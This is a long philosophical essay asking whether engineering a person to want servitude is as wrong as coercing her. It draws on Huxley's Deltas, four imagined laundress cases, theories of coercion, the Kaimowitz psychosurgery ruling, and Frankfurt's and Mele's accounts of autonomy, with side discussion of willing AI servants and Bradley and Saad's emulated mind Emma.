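# Engineering People to Want Servitude: Would It Be as Wrong as Coercion?

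## The thought experiment and its four cases

Engineered willingness is a desire to serve that people deliberately produce in someone else for their own purposes. Philosophers study it through imagined cases because these can leave out the features that usually explain why servitude is wrong. The willing servant is not threatened, enjoys her work and would not be glad to be freed. Most people still feel that whoever made her this way did something wrong, but philosophers disagree about what the wrong could be. One answer is that making a willing servant is a form of coercion, because her makers get the same obedience that a slaveholder gets by force. Other answers appeal to her autonomy, self-respect or welfare, or to her makers' conduct. A more sceptical answer is that people's feeling that the makers did wrong is unjustified, even if we can explain what causes it.

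The usual illustration is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), in which the lower castes of the World State gladly do the dull work of a comfortable society.

### How the World State makes its workers

The World State in *Brave New World* sorts its citizens into five castes, from the Alphas at the top to the Epsilons, who do the most menial jobs. Philosophers usually take their example from the Deltas, one rank above the Epsilons. Nobody gives birth. Technicians fertilise eggs in a factory and grow the embryos in bottles. *Brave New World at 75* (Nicol 2007) recounts that an Alpha or Beta egg produces a single embryo, while each Gamma, Delta or Epsilon egg is cloned into as many as ninety-six. The technicians then dose the embryos with chemicals and hormones according to caste, improving body and mind in the higher castes and deliberately impairing both in the lower ones.

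LitCharts' *Brave New World* summarises the best-known scene of conditioning, which starts in the nursery. Nurses set out bowls of roses and brightly coloured children's books, then wheel in a group of eight-month-old Deltas, who crawl happily towards them. One lever sets off explosions and alarms, and a second sends a mild electric shock through the floor. When the nurses offer the roses and books again, the babies refuse them. The Director of the centre tells his students that the infants will grow up with an "instinctive hatred" of both. His reason is economic, because a love of nature, in the novel's phrase, "keeps no factories busy". The procedure removes two things that a Delta might have come to like better than factory work, but does not make the work itself attractive.

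Sleep-teaching repeats slogans to sleeping children (Nicol quotes "everybody's happy now") until they take them for their own opinions. Citizens who are still discontented take soma, a pleasure drug without side effects, by the half-gramme for a short escape from reality. Threats are rarely necessary because, according to Nicol, every means of control is a distorted form of something people really want.

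Huxley's psychology had a precedent in the work of the American behaviourist John B. Watson, who had used loud noises and, by Nicol's account, electric shocks to make his subjects afraid of harmless things. Watson also boasted that, given twelve infants, he could train any one of them to be a doctor or a thief, regardless of talent. He later admitted that he had exaggerated.

### Huxley on loving one's servitude

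Huxley returned to the novel several times. In a foreword of 1946, Huxley wrote that government by clubs and firing squads was inefficient as well as inhumane. The rulers of a really efficient totalitarian state would control "slaves who do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude". He thought that nobody could come to love servitude without economic security, and that beyond security the rulers would need four inventions:

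- a better technique of suggestion, beginning with infant conditioning and going on to drugs such as scopolamine;
- a science of human differences, so that managers could assign each person to the right place in the hierarchy;
- a narcotic more pleasant and less harmful than gin or heroin;
- a system of eugenics to standardise the population, which would take generations.

The science of human differences would let managers look for people already suited to a job, so they would not always have to change someone to fit it.

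In 1949 George Orwell's publisher sent Aldous Huxley a copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* (2025) reproduces the full text of Huxley's reply, dated 21 October. Huxley praised the book but doubted that rule by the boot on the face could last forever. He thought that within a generation the world's rulers would find infant conditioning and hypnosis under drugs more efficient than clubs and prisons. In his view, they could satisfy their lust for power "just as completely" by "suggesting people into loving their servitude" as by flogging them.

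Nine years later, in *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) used the study of behaviour to support the forecast. He argued that punishment stops unwanted behaviour for a while but does not permanently reduce the tendency to it, and that rewarding desired behaviour works better in the long run. He attributed the World State's near-perfect control to systematic reward, "nearly non-violent manipulation" and genetic standardisation. The manipulation is not entirely non-violent because Delta infants are taught to dislike flowers with electric shocks. Huxley thought conditioning was close at hand in real societies, but he ruled out genetic standardisation, and with it the design of human beings, for a long time to come.

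These claims are mostly about which method works, though Huxley described both Orwell's world and his own as nightmares. Rulers get the same satisfaction from either method, but that does not settle whether their subjects suffer the same wrong. People with the same aim can wrong their victims in different ways, as a mugger and a pickpocket do.

### Why the novel is a poor test

Bertrand Russell reviewed *Brave New World* when it appeared and tried to persuade himself that its well-regulated world would be better than the real one. According to Nicol, he said he could think so at moments, but "I can never make myself feel it". Many readers will recognise the experience, but it is weak evidence about engineered willingness because there is so much else to dislike about the World State.

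The philosopher Adam Bales (2024) opens *Against Willing Servitude* with the flowers and the electric shocks, and remarks that the Deltas do not make a clean thought experiment. Several wrongs occur together. The technicians stunt the Deltas' minds, which would be wrong even if the Deltas then lived at leisure. The nurses hurt and terrify babies, which would be wrong even if the aim were to make them love Mozart. The Deltas' labour benefits the castes above them, so the reader is also reacting to an unjust society. It is unclear how happy the Deltas would be without soma. The whole population has also given up religion and great art for stability, as the biochemist Joseph Needham pointed out in another early review. Recoiling from all of this together therefore tells the reader very little about whether producing a wish to serve is wrong by itself.

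Bales writes about artificial intelligence systems that might one day matter morally for their own sake. He argues that creating such systems as willing servants would impair their autonomy, and he starts with assumptions that simplify the case. The servants are roughly as intelligent as humans, serving makes them happy, and their work never involves doing anything immoral. They could leave at any point but won't, because they want to stay. They came into existence wanting to serve, so nobody has overwritten any earlier desires. The same assumptions can apply to an imagined human servant, and they remove most of the distractions in the novel.

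Bales also supposes that his servants are "mere servants", with no desires except those connected with their service. A machine might be like that, but human beings get hungry and prefer some people's company to others'. The human cases therefore leave the servant her ordinary appetites and affections, but make the wish to serve central to her life. This makes them milder than Bales's case, so any argument of his that depends on the servant having no other desires will need adjusting before it applies to them.

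The servant's freedom to leave is also open to question, because her makers made sure she would not want to. A defender of engineered willingness can argue that nobody is forcing her to stay, since she is free to go. A critic can reply that her makers left her free to go because they had already achieved the same result as locking her in.

Bales separates the question of whether to create willing servants from how to treat those who already exist, and the same distinction is useful for human beings. Once a contented servant exists, it may well be cruel to forbid her the work she loves, but that does not settle whether anyone should have produced her.

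### Four women who wash clothes

In each of the four cases, a grown woman washes other people's clothes and is happy doing it. Laundry is a favourite example of the philosopher Steve Petersen in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), and it is useful here because many people find it tedious but nobody thinks it is wrong. Petersen imagines a launderer who delights in the look and smell of fresh washing for its own sake. Bales concentrates instead on servants who act because a human being desires something. He calls their desires derivative, meaning that the servants have them only because they satisfy what someone else wants. The four women have derivative desires, since they want to serve and do so by washing clothes.

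The *altered adult* has a life of her own and no interest in service. When asked whether she would like to become a laundress, she says no. Someone then changes her brain without her consent, and from the next morning on, she wants to wash the household's clothes more than anything else. She remembers refusing and thinks she was being silly.

The *conditioned child* was an ordinary baby who would have grown up with an ordinary mixture of ambitions. The people who raised her used conditioning and drugs to make service the thing she cares about most, without causing her pain or damaging her intelligence. She had never refused to serve, so her makers, unlike the altered adult's, overrode no settled decision. But she already existed when they intervened, and she would have had a different life if they had left her alone.

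The makers of the *designed person* chose her genes so that she would want to serve. If they had not wanted a servant, they would have made someone else or no one. She cannot complain that they deprived her of a different life, because no other life was available to her. This raises the nonidentity problem, which is the difficulty of explaining how an act can wrong a person whose life is worth living and who would not have existed without it.

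The *natural twin* has exactly the designed person's psychology, including her devotion to other people's laundry, but she got it from an unlikely combination of genes and circumstances that nobody planned. The two women differ only in their histories. If the trouble with the designed person is her state of mind, such as a lack of self-respect, then the natural twin has the same trouble and people ought to regret her condition too. If nothing seems wrong with the natural twin, the objection to the designed person has to rest on what her makers did, or on a view of autonomy in which a desire's origin matters.

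### Coercion, manipulation and autonomy

Coercion means getting someone to act by force, or by a threat that leaves her no acceptable alternative. A laundry owner who confiscates a worker's passport and threatens her family is coercing her. Manipulation means influencing what someone wants or decides by bypassing or corrupting her reasoning. The owner would be manipulating an applicant if he hypnotised her into accepting the job. Autonomy means governing oneself by desires and reasons that are one's own in the relevant sense. Bales uses a similar notion, which he contrasts with having one's actions and desires imposed from outside. He warns that writers use the word for many things, including self-control, authenticity and freedom from coercion, so two philosophers who disagree about whether a willing servant is autonomous may mean different things by it.

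The altered adult is clearly a victim of manipulation, because the change to her brain bypassed her reasoning. The designed person is harder to classify. When her makers acted, there was nobody to threaten and no reasoning to bypass, so neither "coercion" nor "manipulation" fits her easily. Bales quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that coercion and manipulation both "subject the will of one person to that of another". That description might be broad enough to include a woman whose makers decided, before she existed, what she would want.

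The word "slavery" poses a different problem, because writers disagree about whether a slave can be willing. Huxley called people slaves even if they loved their condition, but Petersen holds that a slave must be working against her will. The choice of word cannot settle the moral question, and "servant" has the advantage of leaving it open.

### From robots back to human beings

Philosophers recently came to the question by thinking about machines. In 2006 Mark Walker published an online essay about an imaginary robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, that is intelligent enough to count as a person. Its highest goal is to look after the buyer's own children, and once switched on it hurries to the house and begs to start. Walker concluded that its makers had produced a "happy slave" and robbed it of the ability to choose its own plan of life. *Designing People to Serve* (Petersen 2011) quotes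 these passages to dispute them.

Petersen had already taken the other side in his paper of 2007, where he defended the building of robots that are persons and that want, by design, to do work human beings dislike. He knew of only one persistent objection, and it appeared in all the literature he had seen on the subject. If people may build robots that want to serve, then they may engineer human beings who want to serve, and surely they may not. He named the human practice engineered human servitude and defined it as "the engineering and employment of human persons who desire, by design", to do tasks that typical humans find unpleasant or inconvenient. The Deltas, he said, are a fair example, depending on the details. The objection has two premises:

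1. Engineered human servitude is morally impermissible.
2. Engineered human servitude is relevantly like the robot case.

If both are true, building willing robots is wrong too. Petersen shares the intuition that engineering human servants is wrong, but he finds it "quite difficult to say exactly why". He argues that Kantian, Aristotelian and utilitarian ethics each either fail to explain the wrong or explain it in a way that does not apply to robots. An Aristotelian, for instance, can say that human beings are meant to live in a particular way and that the engineers have cut their servants off from it. Petersen agrees that this would be a very good explanation if it were true, but it would not undermine his thesis, because robots have no natural way of life to lose.

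That concession matters more when the question is about human beings. Petersen wanted to block an argument that runs from humans to robots, and an explanation that works only for humans is enough to block it. But such an explanation would also show what is wrong with engineering a human servant. So even if every step of his survey is right, it shows only that no theory condemns both practices, not that none condemns the human one.

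Petersen also limits his defence to creating people who want to serve from the start. He says it is uncontroversially wrong to change an existing person's desires into servile ones that she would have rejected, so he does not defend the case of the altered adult. The conditioned child falls somewhere between the two, since she existed before she was conditioned but had no opinion about laundry for her makers to override. The Deltas are an awkward example for him for the same reason. The World State designs them in the bottle and then conditions them in the nursery, using shocks to teach them not to crawl towards roses.

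Petersen defends creating a person designed to love doing laundry. He argues that she is exactly as free as a molecular duplicate produced by natural selection would be, and that adding her contented life to the world does not make the world worse. He distrusts the gut reaction against her because such reactions have a poor record. But he thinks she must be free to leave if she reasons herself out of her love of laundry, and that people would owe her dirty clothes if the world ever ran out. He also admits that he sometimes still feels there is something "ethically fishy" about the practice. Bales imposes much the same conditions on his artificial servants but reaches the opposite verdict, so the two disagree about the morality of a case whose facts they largely agree on.

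## How remaking a person's will compares with forcing it

Even Petersen, who defends making the designed person, thinks it is plainly wrong to change the altered adult's desires. If engineering willingness is ever as bad as coercion, it should be in her case. Her natural counterpart is the threatened servant, the laundry worker whose employer took her passport and threatened her family.

### What makes a threat wrong

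Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. The coercer means to stop someone from doing something. He tells her that if she does it, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to her than not doing it. She believes him and does not do it, partly to make the consequence less likely. The threatened servant's case meets all of these conditions, but the altered adult's meets almost none. The people who altered her announced no consequence, and she stays because she likes the work.

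Nozick left direct force out of his analysis of coercion, although older writers had treated it as central. Aquinas described coercion as a necessity that one agent imposes on another, so that the other cannot do the contrary, and called it "altogether repugnant to the will". In *Coercion*, the philosopher Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which determines how someone's body moves, from volitional coercion, which arranges her situation so that she has to act to avoid harm. If the makers held the altered adult down on an operating table, they physically coerced her once, and as a result she washes clothes voluntarily for decades without further physical force.

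Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) goes further toward explaining why coercion is wrong than a list of its conditions does. In his view, a threat proposes to leave someone worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights, and it coerces her only if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Making the threat is wrong because carrying it out would be wrong. This explanation has exceptions, since a blackmailer can act wrongly by threatening to reveal something he has a right to reveal. But it fits the threatened servant well, and it makes the altered adult's complaint simpler than hers. The people who altered the adult violated her rights without threatening her first, so their act can be a serious wrong without being coercion.

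Philosophers who define a threat as a proposal to make someone "worse off" need a baseline for the comparison. In Nozick's best-known example, a slaveholder who beats his slave every day proposes to spare him one beating if he performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, but a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen. Nozick's rule was that when the two baselines give different results, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave presumably prefers the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

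Nozick's rule gives odd results once somebody has engineered the preferences. Suppose the altered adult's employer says he will send her away unless she works on Sundays too. She ought to be free already, so he is proposing nothing worse than she is owed. But she would much rather stay, so Nozick's rule counts his proposal to free her as a threat. This is less absurd than it sounds, because her makers have given him power over her. Still, the rule treats losing her place as the injury, regardless of how she came to want it. Wertheimer's approach does better here, because what a person is owed does not depend on what someone has made her want.

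David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a pittance to work. If the employer has also been stopping people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the offer with the life the worker could have had without that interference, and counts it as coercive. The altered adult is in a similar position. She may leave whenever she likes, but she would have left long ago if her makers had not interfered with her wish to go. One reply to Zimmerman is that the job offer itself traps no one, so any coercion lies in stopping the boats. By the same reasoning, the wrong to the altered adult lies in the operation, and the laundry job itself may not be wrong.

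The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* list Joseph Raz with Wertheimer among those who judge threats against a moral standard. Raz's remark that coercion and manipulation both subject one person's will to another's is also a reason to group the two women together. In the passage that Bales quotes, Raz bases this remark on the idea that autonomy is "in part a social ideal" that concerns the proper relations between people. Michael Garnett has since argued that this subjection is bad for the person who undergoes it even when the coercer does nothing wrong.

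### The two women compared

| | Threatened servant | Altered adult |
|---|---|---|
| What the other person acts on | Her options: leaving now has a terrible price | Her desires: leaving costs nothing, but she no longer wants to |
| Her reasoning | Engaged: she weighs the threat and gives in | Bypassed during the change; afterwards it works normally, starting from the new desire |
| Frustration | Every day | None once the change is complete |
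| Power to object | She can object, at least in private, and look for a way out | She objected beforehand and sees nothing to object to now |
| When the pressure ends | She leaves | She stays |

A threat works only on someone who can reason. The threatened servant has to understand what her employer says, believe it and conclude that giving in is sensible. Mark Fowler similarly described coercion as imposing a choice that it would be contrary to practical reason to refuse. The operation on the altered adult did not rely on her reasoning, and would have worked just as well on someone who could not follow an argument.

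Harry Frankfurt's account of coercion makes the two cases more alike. He thought a coercive threat makes the victim want to avoid the penalty so strongly that she is moved to comply whether or not she thinks it reasonable. If so, the employer also produces a desire that bypasses his victim's judgement. Few philosophers have accepted this account, and most victims of threats do seem to know what they are doing. Even a panic that overwhelms someone's judgement is a desire to escape something, unlike the altered adult's love of laundry. Once the employer is in prison and she has her passport back, the threatened servant has no reason to go on washing.

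The employer therefore has to keep his threat credible for as long as he wants the work done, whereas the makers finish their task in one night. The laundress would keep working even if they died the next day.

### Worse, equally bad or less bad

The argument that remaking is worse is that a threatened servant keeps her own opinion of her employer, even though he controls what she does. She hates what he is doing. She can save money in secret or warn her sister not to take the same job, and if the police break down the door, she will go with them. The altered adult has the most reason to complain, but her makers have changed her so that she would send the police away.

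The claim that the makers have removed the person who could resist is partly figurative. The altered adult keeps her memories and friends, and even remembers refusing. Erasing everything about the earlier woman would have been close to killing her, but her makers changed only one central desire. Many people would rather wake up with a harmless passion for ironing than spend twenty years afraid for their children. So the argument is convincing when the change is deep and lasting and the threat is comparatively mild, but it does not show that every alteration is worse than every threat.

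Someone who thinks the two wrongs are equal can appeal to Raz. In both cases, one person decides what another will do with her life, and whether he works through her fears or her wishes is a matter of technique. The appeal has some force, because it explains why the altered adult's cheerfulness does not reassure us. But it establishes only that the two cases have something in common. Theft and fraud both deprive people of property, but it does not follow that every fraud is as bad as every theft. To defend equality, one would have to show that subjection is nearly all that is wrong with coercion, and that leaves out the threatened servant's misery. It also leaves out the coerced person's alienation from her own action, which Elinor Mason emphasises and which the altered adult does not feel.

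The case for calling remaking less bad than forcing starts with how long each victim's wishes are frustrated. The threatened servant wants to be elsewhere every day for twenty years, whereas the altered adult's makers overrode one wish and nobody has frustrated her since. According to Stephen White, a coercer also makes his victim responsible for preventing whatever he threatens, which is often a burden she should not have to bear. The threatened servant knows she will blame herself if she runs and her sister is hurt, a worry the altered adult does not have.

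Suppose a slaveholder gives the people he keeps by force a drug that makes them love their work. If thwarted desires were the only thing wrong with slavery, he would have stopped doing wrong without freeing anyone. He has relieved a great deal of misery, and if the slaves were certain to remain slaves, someone might even welcome the drug as a mercy. But he could have relieved the same misery by freeing them, and he chose the method that let him keep them. Their settled wish to leave still counts morally against him, even though he has erased it.

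The three verdicts depend on different parts of the wrong. Threats usually cause more suffering, while alterations usually leave the victim less able to recover what she lost, so which is worse depends on the particular threat and alteration. But altering an adult to want servitude is still a wrong comparable in seriousness to ordinary coercion, even if she is now happy.

### Consent that the change produces

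People who remake a woman's will so that she wants to serve may reply that they can ask her whether she approves. She will say she is glad they did it and would have consented if she had known how pleasant it would be.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, discuss this reply using Emma, an imaginary emulation of a human brain that a company trains to be safe and useful. Emma's mind is much like a human's, and they argue largely from what it would be wrong to do to a human. When she starts to believe that it would be wrong for humans to dominate minds like hers, the company deletes the belief. Bradley and Saad call this wrongful brainwashing because it bypasses the ways she would normally form beliefs. The company might try to excuse itself by getting her consent, but it would face what they call a start-up problem, because the process that makes her willing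 to consent has to begin before she is willing, and therefore without her consent.

They add that she could not give informed consent, since the company has to deceive her to test her. They also think that a treatment needs stronger evidence of consent than a routine one if it would normally harm the person and is mainly for other people's benefit, as when someone offers a kidney to a stranger. And because the company keeps altering her psychology, her agreement at one stage does not guarantee that she would agree at the next.

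The start-up problem applies unchanged to the altered adult. Consent is permission for an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it, and she has to give it before the act. She can forgive her makers later, but forgiveness isn't consent. A man whom paramedics revive while he is unconscious may thank them later, and his thanks are some evidence that they judged his interests correctly, because he could have been angry instead. The altered adult's makers designed the change so that she would approve of her new life. She would have approved just as warmly of any other life they had made her want, so her approval is evidence only that the procedure worked.

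Her present wishes still matter for how she is treated from now on, and forcing her away from the laundry might wrong her a second time. But agreeing to work tomorrow doesn't mean she agreed to the operation.

### A patient who agreed to brain surgery

In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), the Wayne County Circuit Court considered a real case in which the setting seemed to have produced the consent. In 1955 a county court had committed a man, whom the judges called John Doe, to a state hospital as a "criminal sexual psychopath" without trying him for the killing of a student nurse. Seventeen years later, two doctors at a Detroit clinic wanted to compare brain surgery with a hormone-suppressing drug for controlling violent men. They planned to use twenty-four subjects, but Doe was the only suitable candidate they found for the surgery. He signed a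 consent form, and two review committees approved. The doctors were about to put electrodes into his brain in January 1973 when Kaimowitz, the plaintiff, learned of the plan and told a newspaper.

The state withdrew the money, and in March the court held that Doe's detention was unconstitutional. It also ruled that involuntarily detained patients could not give valid consent to experimental psychosurgery, because consent has to be competent, knowing and voluntary, and none of the three could be reliably established. Doctors knew too little about the risks for anyone to give knowing consent. Years of having other people make nearly all his decisions weakened a patient's capacity to make this one. He could hardly choose freely when his release might depend on pleasing the staff. The court called the setting "inherently coercive", even if nobody put direct pressure on him. Doe had testified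 that small privileges, such as a lamp in his room, came to matter enormously.

Andrew Watson, a doctor who gave evidence, preferred to call this pressure rather than coercion, because "coercion" suggests that somebody is doing it deliberately. Nozick would have agreed, since no one had threatened Doe. The judges evidently thought that consent can fail to be voluntary even when nobody is coercing the person.

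In January, while Doe was still in the clinic, he told a committee member that he would want the operation even if he were free, provided that tests showed it would help. After his release he withdrew his consent. The court thought the comparison important, though Doe is only one man and may have learned more about the risks in the meantime. He could change his mind because the doctors had not yet operated. If they had already given him a wish to please the hospital, no one could have learned anything from his release.

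The court also held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers a person's power to generate ideas as well as to express them, and that no privacy deserves more protection than the privacy of the mind. The free-speech argument relied on evidence that psychosurgery blunts emotion and limits the ability to produce new ideas. It would help the altered adult less, because she is as quick and inventive as ever and only her desires have changed. The privacy argument fits her better because it concerns intrusion into the mind, whether or not the intrusion causes damage.

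*Kaimowitz* was the first court case about whether psychosurgery was proper, according to Law Quadrangle, the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, and the judges in the Californian case of *Aden v. Younger* later called it instructive and persuasive. But it was a trial court's decision, and it applied only to detained patients and experimental surgery. The *Kaimowitz* court expressly allowed that such patients might be able to consent if the operation became an accepted treatment. A federal advisory body, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, was more permissive. Its report *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977) recommended extra safeguards for prisoners, minors and people in mental institutions, and said that surgeons should operate only to meet the health needs of the individual patient. Under that rule, surgeons could not operate on a healthy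 woman to make her a better laundress, even with her prior consent.

### Whether the method matters

The altered adult's makers changed her brain directly, but they might have got the same result by cutting her off from her friends and praising her whenever she ironed. The philosopher Neil Levy argued in *Neuroethics* (2007) that such differences in method do not matter in themselves. His parity principle holds that any reason for objecting to a change in someone's brain applies equally to a change in her surroundings, wherever that reason is present. If making a person servile with an electrode is wrong because it bypasses her reason, then using isolation and flattery is equally wrong when they bypass her reason to the same degree.

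Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel disagreed in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). They distinguished direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, from indirect ones that reach a person through her own perception and thought. She can examine and reject a bad argument, but she has no comparable way to reject an electrical current. They concluded that the law should recognise a right to mental self-determination and criminalise severe interference with other people's minds.

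Their distinction explains why people tolerate advertising but would never tolerate a drug in the water supply that had the same effect. It works less well for children. The Delta infants in *Brave New World* were conditioned through their senses, with roses and electric shocks, yet a baby can no more resist a shock than an adult can resist an electrode in the brain. Levy's principle seems to suit the conditioned child better because it focuses on what she could do about the influence. Bublitz and Merkel's distinction works better where an adult still has some power to resist. An isolated woman can begin to wonder why nobody visits her any more, whereas the altered adult had no chance to question what was happening.

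The law protects bodies more thoroughly than minds. As the judges in *Kaimowitz* remarked, a surgeon who operates without informed consent commits a battery, so the altered adult could already sue whoever cut into her brain. She has less protection if her makers changed her without touching her body. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes a right to respect for "physical and mental integrity", but in very general terms. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. American states have mostly relied on privacy law. Colorado and California extended their data-protection laws to neural data in 2024, and Connecticut passed a similar measure in 2025, effective July 2026. Laws about who may read brain data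 do little for someone whose desires another person has rewritten, and a general offence of the kind Bublitz and Merkel proposed would do much more.

### Changing the minds of wrongdoers

Some philosophers defend altering people without their consent, usually to stop them from doing something terrible. In 2012, Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a God Machine that monitors everyone's thoughts. It leaves people alone until someone is about to commit a grave wrong such as murder, then changes his intention without his noticing, so he believes he has thought better of it. Savulescu and Persson were answering John Harris, who had argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that people who cannot choose to do wrong deserve no credit for doing right. They replied that even if the machine reduces people's autonomy, the lives it saves can matter more.

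A policeman who seizes the murderer's arm saves the same life and leaves the murderer's mind unaltered. If remaking is always worse than forcing, we should prefer the policeman even when he is a little less reliable than the God Machine, and Harris's readers may well agree. The murderer under arrest at least knows that someone has stopped him. But it is much harder to believe that a victim should die so that her killer can remain free to intend her death. The God Machine therefore gives us strong reason to think that the wrong of altering a will can sometimes be outweighed. It doesn't support what the laundress's makers did, because all they prevented was her refusal to wash their clothes.

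Thomas Douglas (2014) made a related argument about punishment, questioning most writers' assumption that medical treatment for offenders requires consent. States imprison offenders without asking them, on the ground that their crimes have made them liable to it, and he argued that a crime might make someone liable to certain medical interventions too. He did not think an appeal to the right to bodily integrity could defeat this argument. The assumption he questioned underlies a debate Kiener notes over offering sex offenders earlier release if they accept chemical castration, where the worry is that an offer made to a prisoner may itself be coercive.

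Someone who thinks remaking is worse than forcing could also reply that prison limits what an offender can do but leaves him free to despise his jailers, while a drug that changes what he wants takes away something prison leaves him. Douglas's defenders can respond that prisons also try to reform people, though a prisoner can sit through a course on anger and remain unmoved. Either way, an offender's liability to such treatment depends on his crime. The altered adult has committed no crime, so even a reader who accepts everything that Douglas and Savulescu and Persson say has no reason to excuse her makers.

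### A person with no earlier will

The objections to altering the woman all depend on her having existed beforehand. She had refused, she could have given or withheld consent, and the makers bypassed her reasoning. This is less true of the conditioned child and not true at all of the designed person, who did not exist before being made.

Bradley and Saad distinguish training values into someone from creating her with them. They discuss Petersen's "Person-o-matic", a machine that produces artificial people to order, and argue that even if there were nothing wrong with using it, that would not excuse Emma's treatment. Nobody can build Emma with the right values from the start, so the company has to train them into her, and the brainwashing happens during that training. They have doubts about the Person-o-matic too, but these concern self-respect and the chance to revise one's values. Their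 objection to brainwashing does not apply to someone the machine makes content from the start.

Theories of coercion run into the same difficulty. Nozick requires the coercer to communicate with somebody, and the designed person did not yet exist when her makers chose her genes. Wertheimer compares the victim's position with the one she ought to be in, but she was not yet in any position. Zimmerman would compare her life with what it would have been without her makers' interference, but without it she would not have had one. Raz's formula comes closest, since her makers did arrange that her will, once she had one, would follow other people's. But the complaint is then about the kind of will she has and who chose it, not about the overriding of an earlier will. A critic may say that her desires are not her own, as many people say of the student in Alfred Mele's example whose dean hypnotises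 her into working hard, or that her makers showed a manipulative character. Either charge might be right, but the critic cannot establish it by comparing her design to coercion, because there was nobody for her makers to coerce.

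## Whether an implanted desire can be a person's own

The altered adult loves washing clothes because other people changed her brain. But genes, parents and advertisers also give people desires they never asked for, and most of those desires still seem to be their own. To show that her love of washing clothes is different, a critic needs to explain what makes a desire someone's own. Philosophers disagree about whether this depends only on how a person's mind works now, or also on how it came to work that way.

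### Frankfurt and the willing addict

Frankfurt published the best-known theory of this kind in 1971, and in it a desire's history is irrelevant. Sider's teaching handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines the main terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire move you to act. A smoker who lights up while wishing her craving didn't move her has a second-order volition against it. In Frankfurt's view, a desire is fully a person's own when she wants it to move her.

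Frankfurt compares two drug addicts, both of whom will take the drug whatever they think about it. The unwilling addict hates his craving, so when he acts on it, something alien to him has moved him. The willing addict is glad to have the craving. Talbert (2009) explains in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* that Frankfurt denies that the willing addict has free will, because he would act on the craving even if he turned against it. But the addict has made the craving his own by endorsing it, and we can blame him for acting on it.

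The altered adult is very like the willing addict. She wants to wash clothes, approves of wanting it and thinks her earlier refusal was silly. The desire may be too strong for her to resist if she ever changed her mind, in which case Frankfurt would say that she lacks free will, but it is still hers. Her makers changed her opinion of service as well as her desires. Frankfurt would object only if they had left her opinion as it was, because she would then be appalled by her own desire to serve, like the unwilling addict.

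John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think this makes the theory implausible. They call it a "mesh" theory, because it requires only that the desires that move someone fit the desires she wants to be moved by. Brainwashing can produce both sets of desires. The theory also faces a threat of regress. If a desire is mine because I have a higher-order desire to be moved by it, we can ask what makes the higher-order desire mine. Frankfurt kept his view. He accepted that a person is responsible for what she does even if others have thoroughly manipulated her psychology, provided she has the right attitude to the desires that move her.

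Talbert defends this conclusion with a variation on one of Alfred Mele's examples, in which manipulators turn a gentle woman called Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she then injures someone out of malice, her victim can reasonably resent her. Blame is a response to the ill will people show us, and Beth's ill will is real whoever put it there. By the same reasoning, a customer whose shirts come back carefully ironed can be grateful to the altered adult, because she did take care over them.

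This is persuasive about blame and gratitude, but the altered adult may deserve the customer's thanks without governing her own life. A man whose parents frightened him into becoming a doctor can be truly kind to his patients, and they can be right to thank him. He can still think at fifty that somebody else chose his career. Philosophers often discuss responsibility for an action together with ownership of the desire behind it, because a person who has one usually has the other. But a critic of engineered willingness mainly needs to show that the servant's desire to serve is not her own.

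### Mele's two students

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele described two graduate students: Ann, who is hard-working, and Beth, who is not, though she is doing well in her own way. Their dean cannot bear Beth's idleness, so he hypnotises her until she matches Ann in every psychological respect that matters. Frankfurt would then have to judge the two women's autonomy the same way, since both work hard and approve of working hard. Most people think that Ann is autonomous and that the dean has badly damaged Beth's autonomy. If they are right, autonomy depends partly on a person's history, as history-sensitive theories hold.

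Mele does not claim that every outside influence spoils a desire. He distinguishes causing someone to have a desire from compelling her to have it, and in outline he counts her as compelled when all of the following are true:

- The process that gave her the desire bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.
- She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
- She is practically unable to shed the desire, meaning that she cannot give it up or weaken it.
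- Nothing else that she values, now or earlier, would lead her to identify with it, leaving aside values that she acquired by the same sort of bypassing.

A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make her hate tobacco is not compelled, because she arranged the hypnosis. The altered adult is compelled if she cannot get rid of her new desire, since her makers bypassed her reasoning against her wishes and she had never cared for service. The conditioned child's case is less certain because a baby has few capacities to bypass, though her makers did take advantage of the years when she could not yet question what they were doing.

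The designed person had no capacities when her makers chose her genes. Bales reads Mele as allowing for this. On his reading, someone can be compelled from the start if her makers build in desires that she is practically unable to shed. Bales argues that his artificial servants meet this condition because they have no contrary desires that could ever lead them to give up serving. He also thinks that a created being with a broader range of desires, many of which it could shed, might have unimpaired autonomy. A human laundress has friends, appetites and bad days, any of which might put her off the work, so Mele's theory gives much weaker reason to worry about her than about someone who could never tire of it.

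The designed person and her natural twin have minds that are exactly alike, so if the designed person cannot shed her love of service, neither can her twin. A critic who thinks that being stuck with a desire from birth makes it compelled must therefore say the same about both women. To treat them differently, the critic needs to show why it matters that someone deliberately gave one of them the desire.

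### Asking her to look back

John Christman proposed a historical test that relies on the person's own judgment. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asked whether she resisted the process by which she acquired the desire, or would have resisted if she had been paying attention to it. Her answer counts only if she is minimally rational, is not deceiving herself and is free from influences that inhibit reflection. In later work, he asked whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on how she acquired it.

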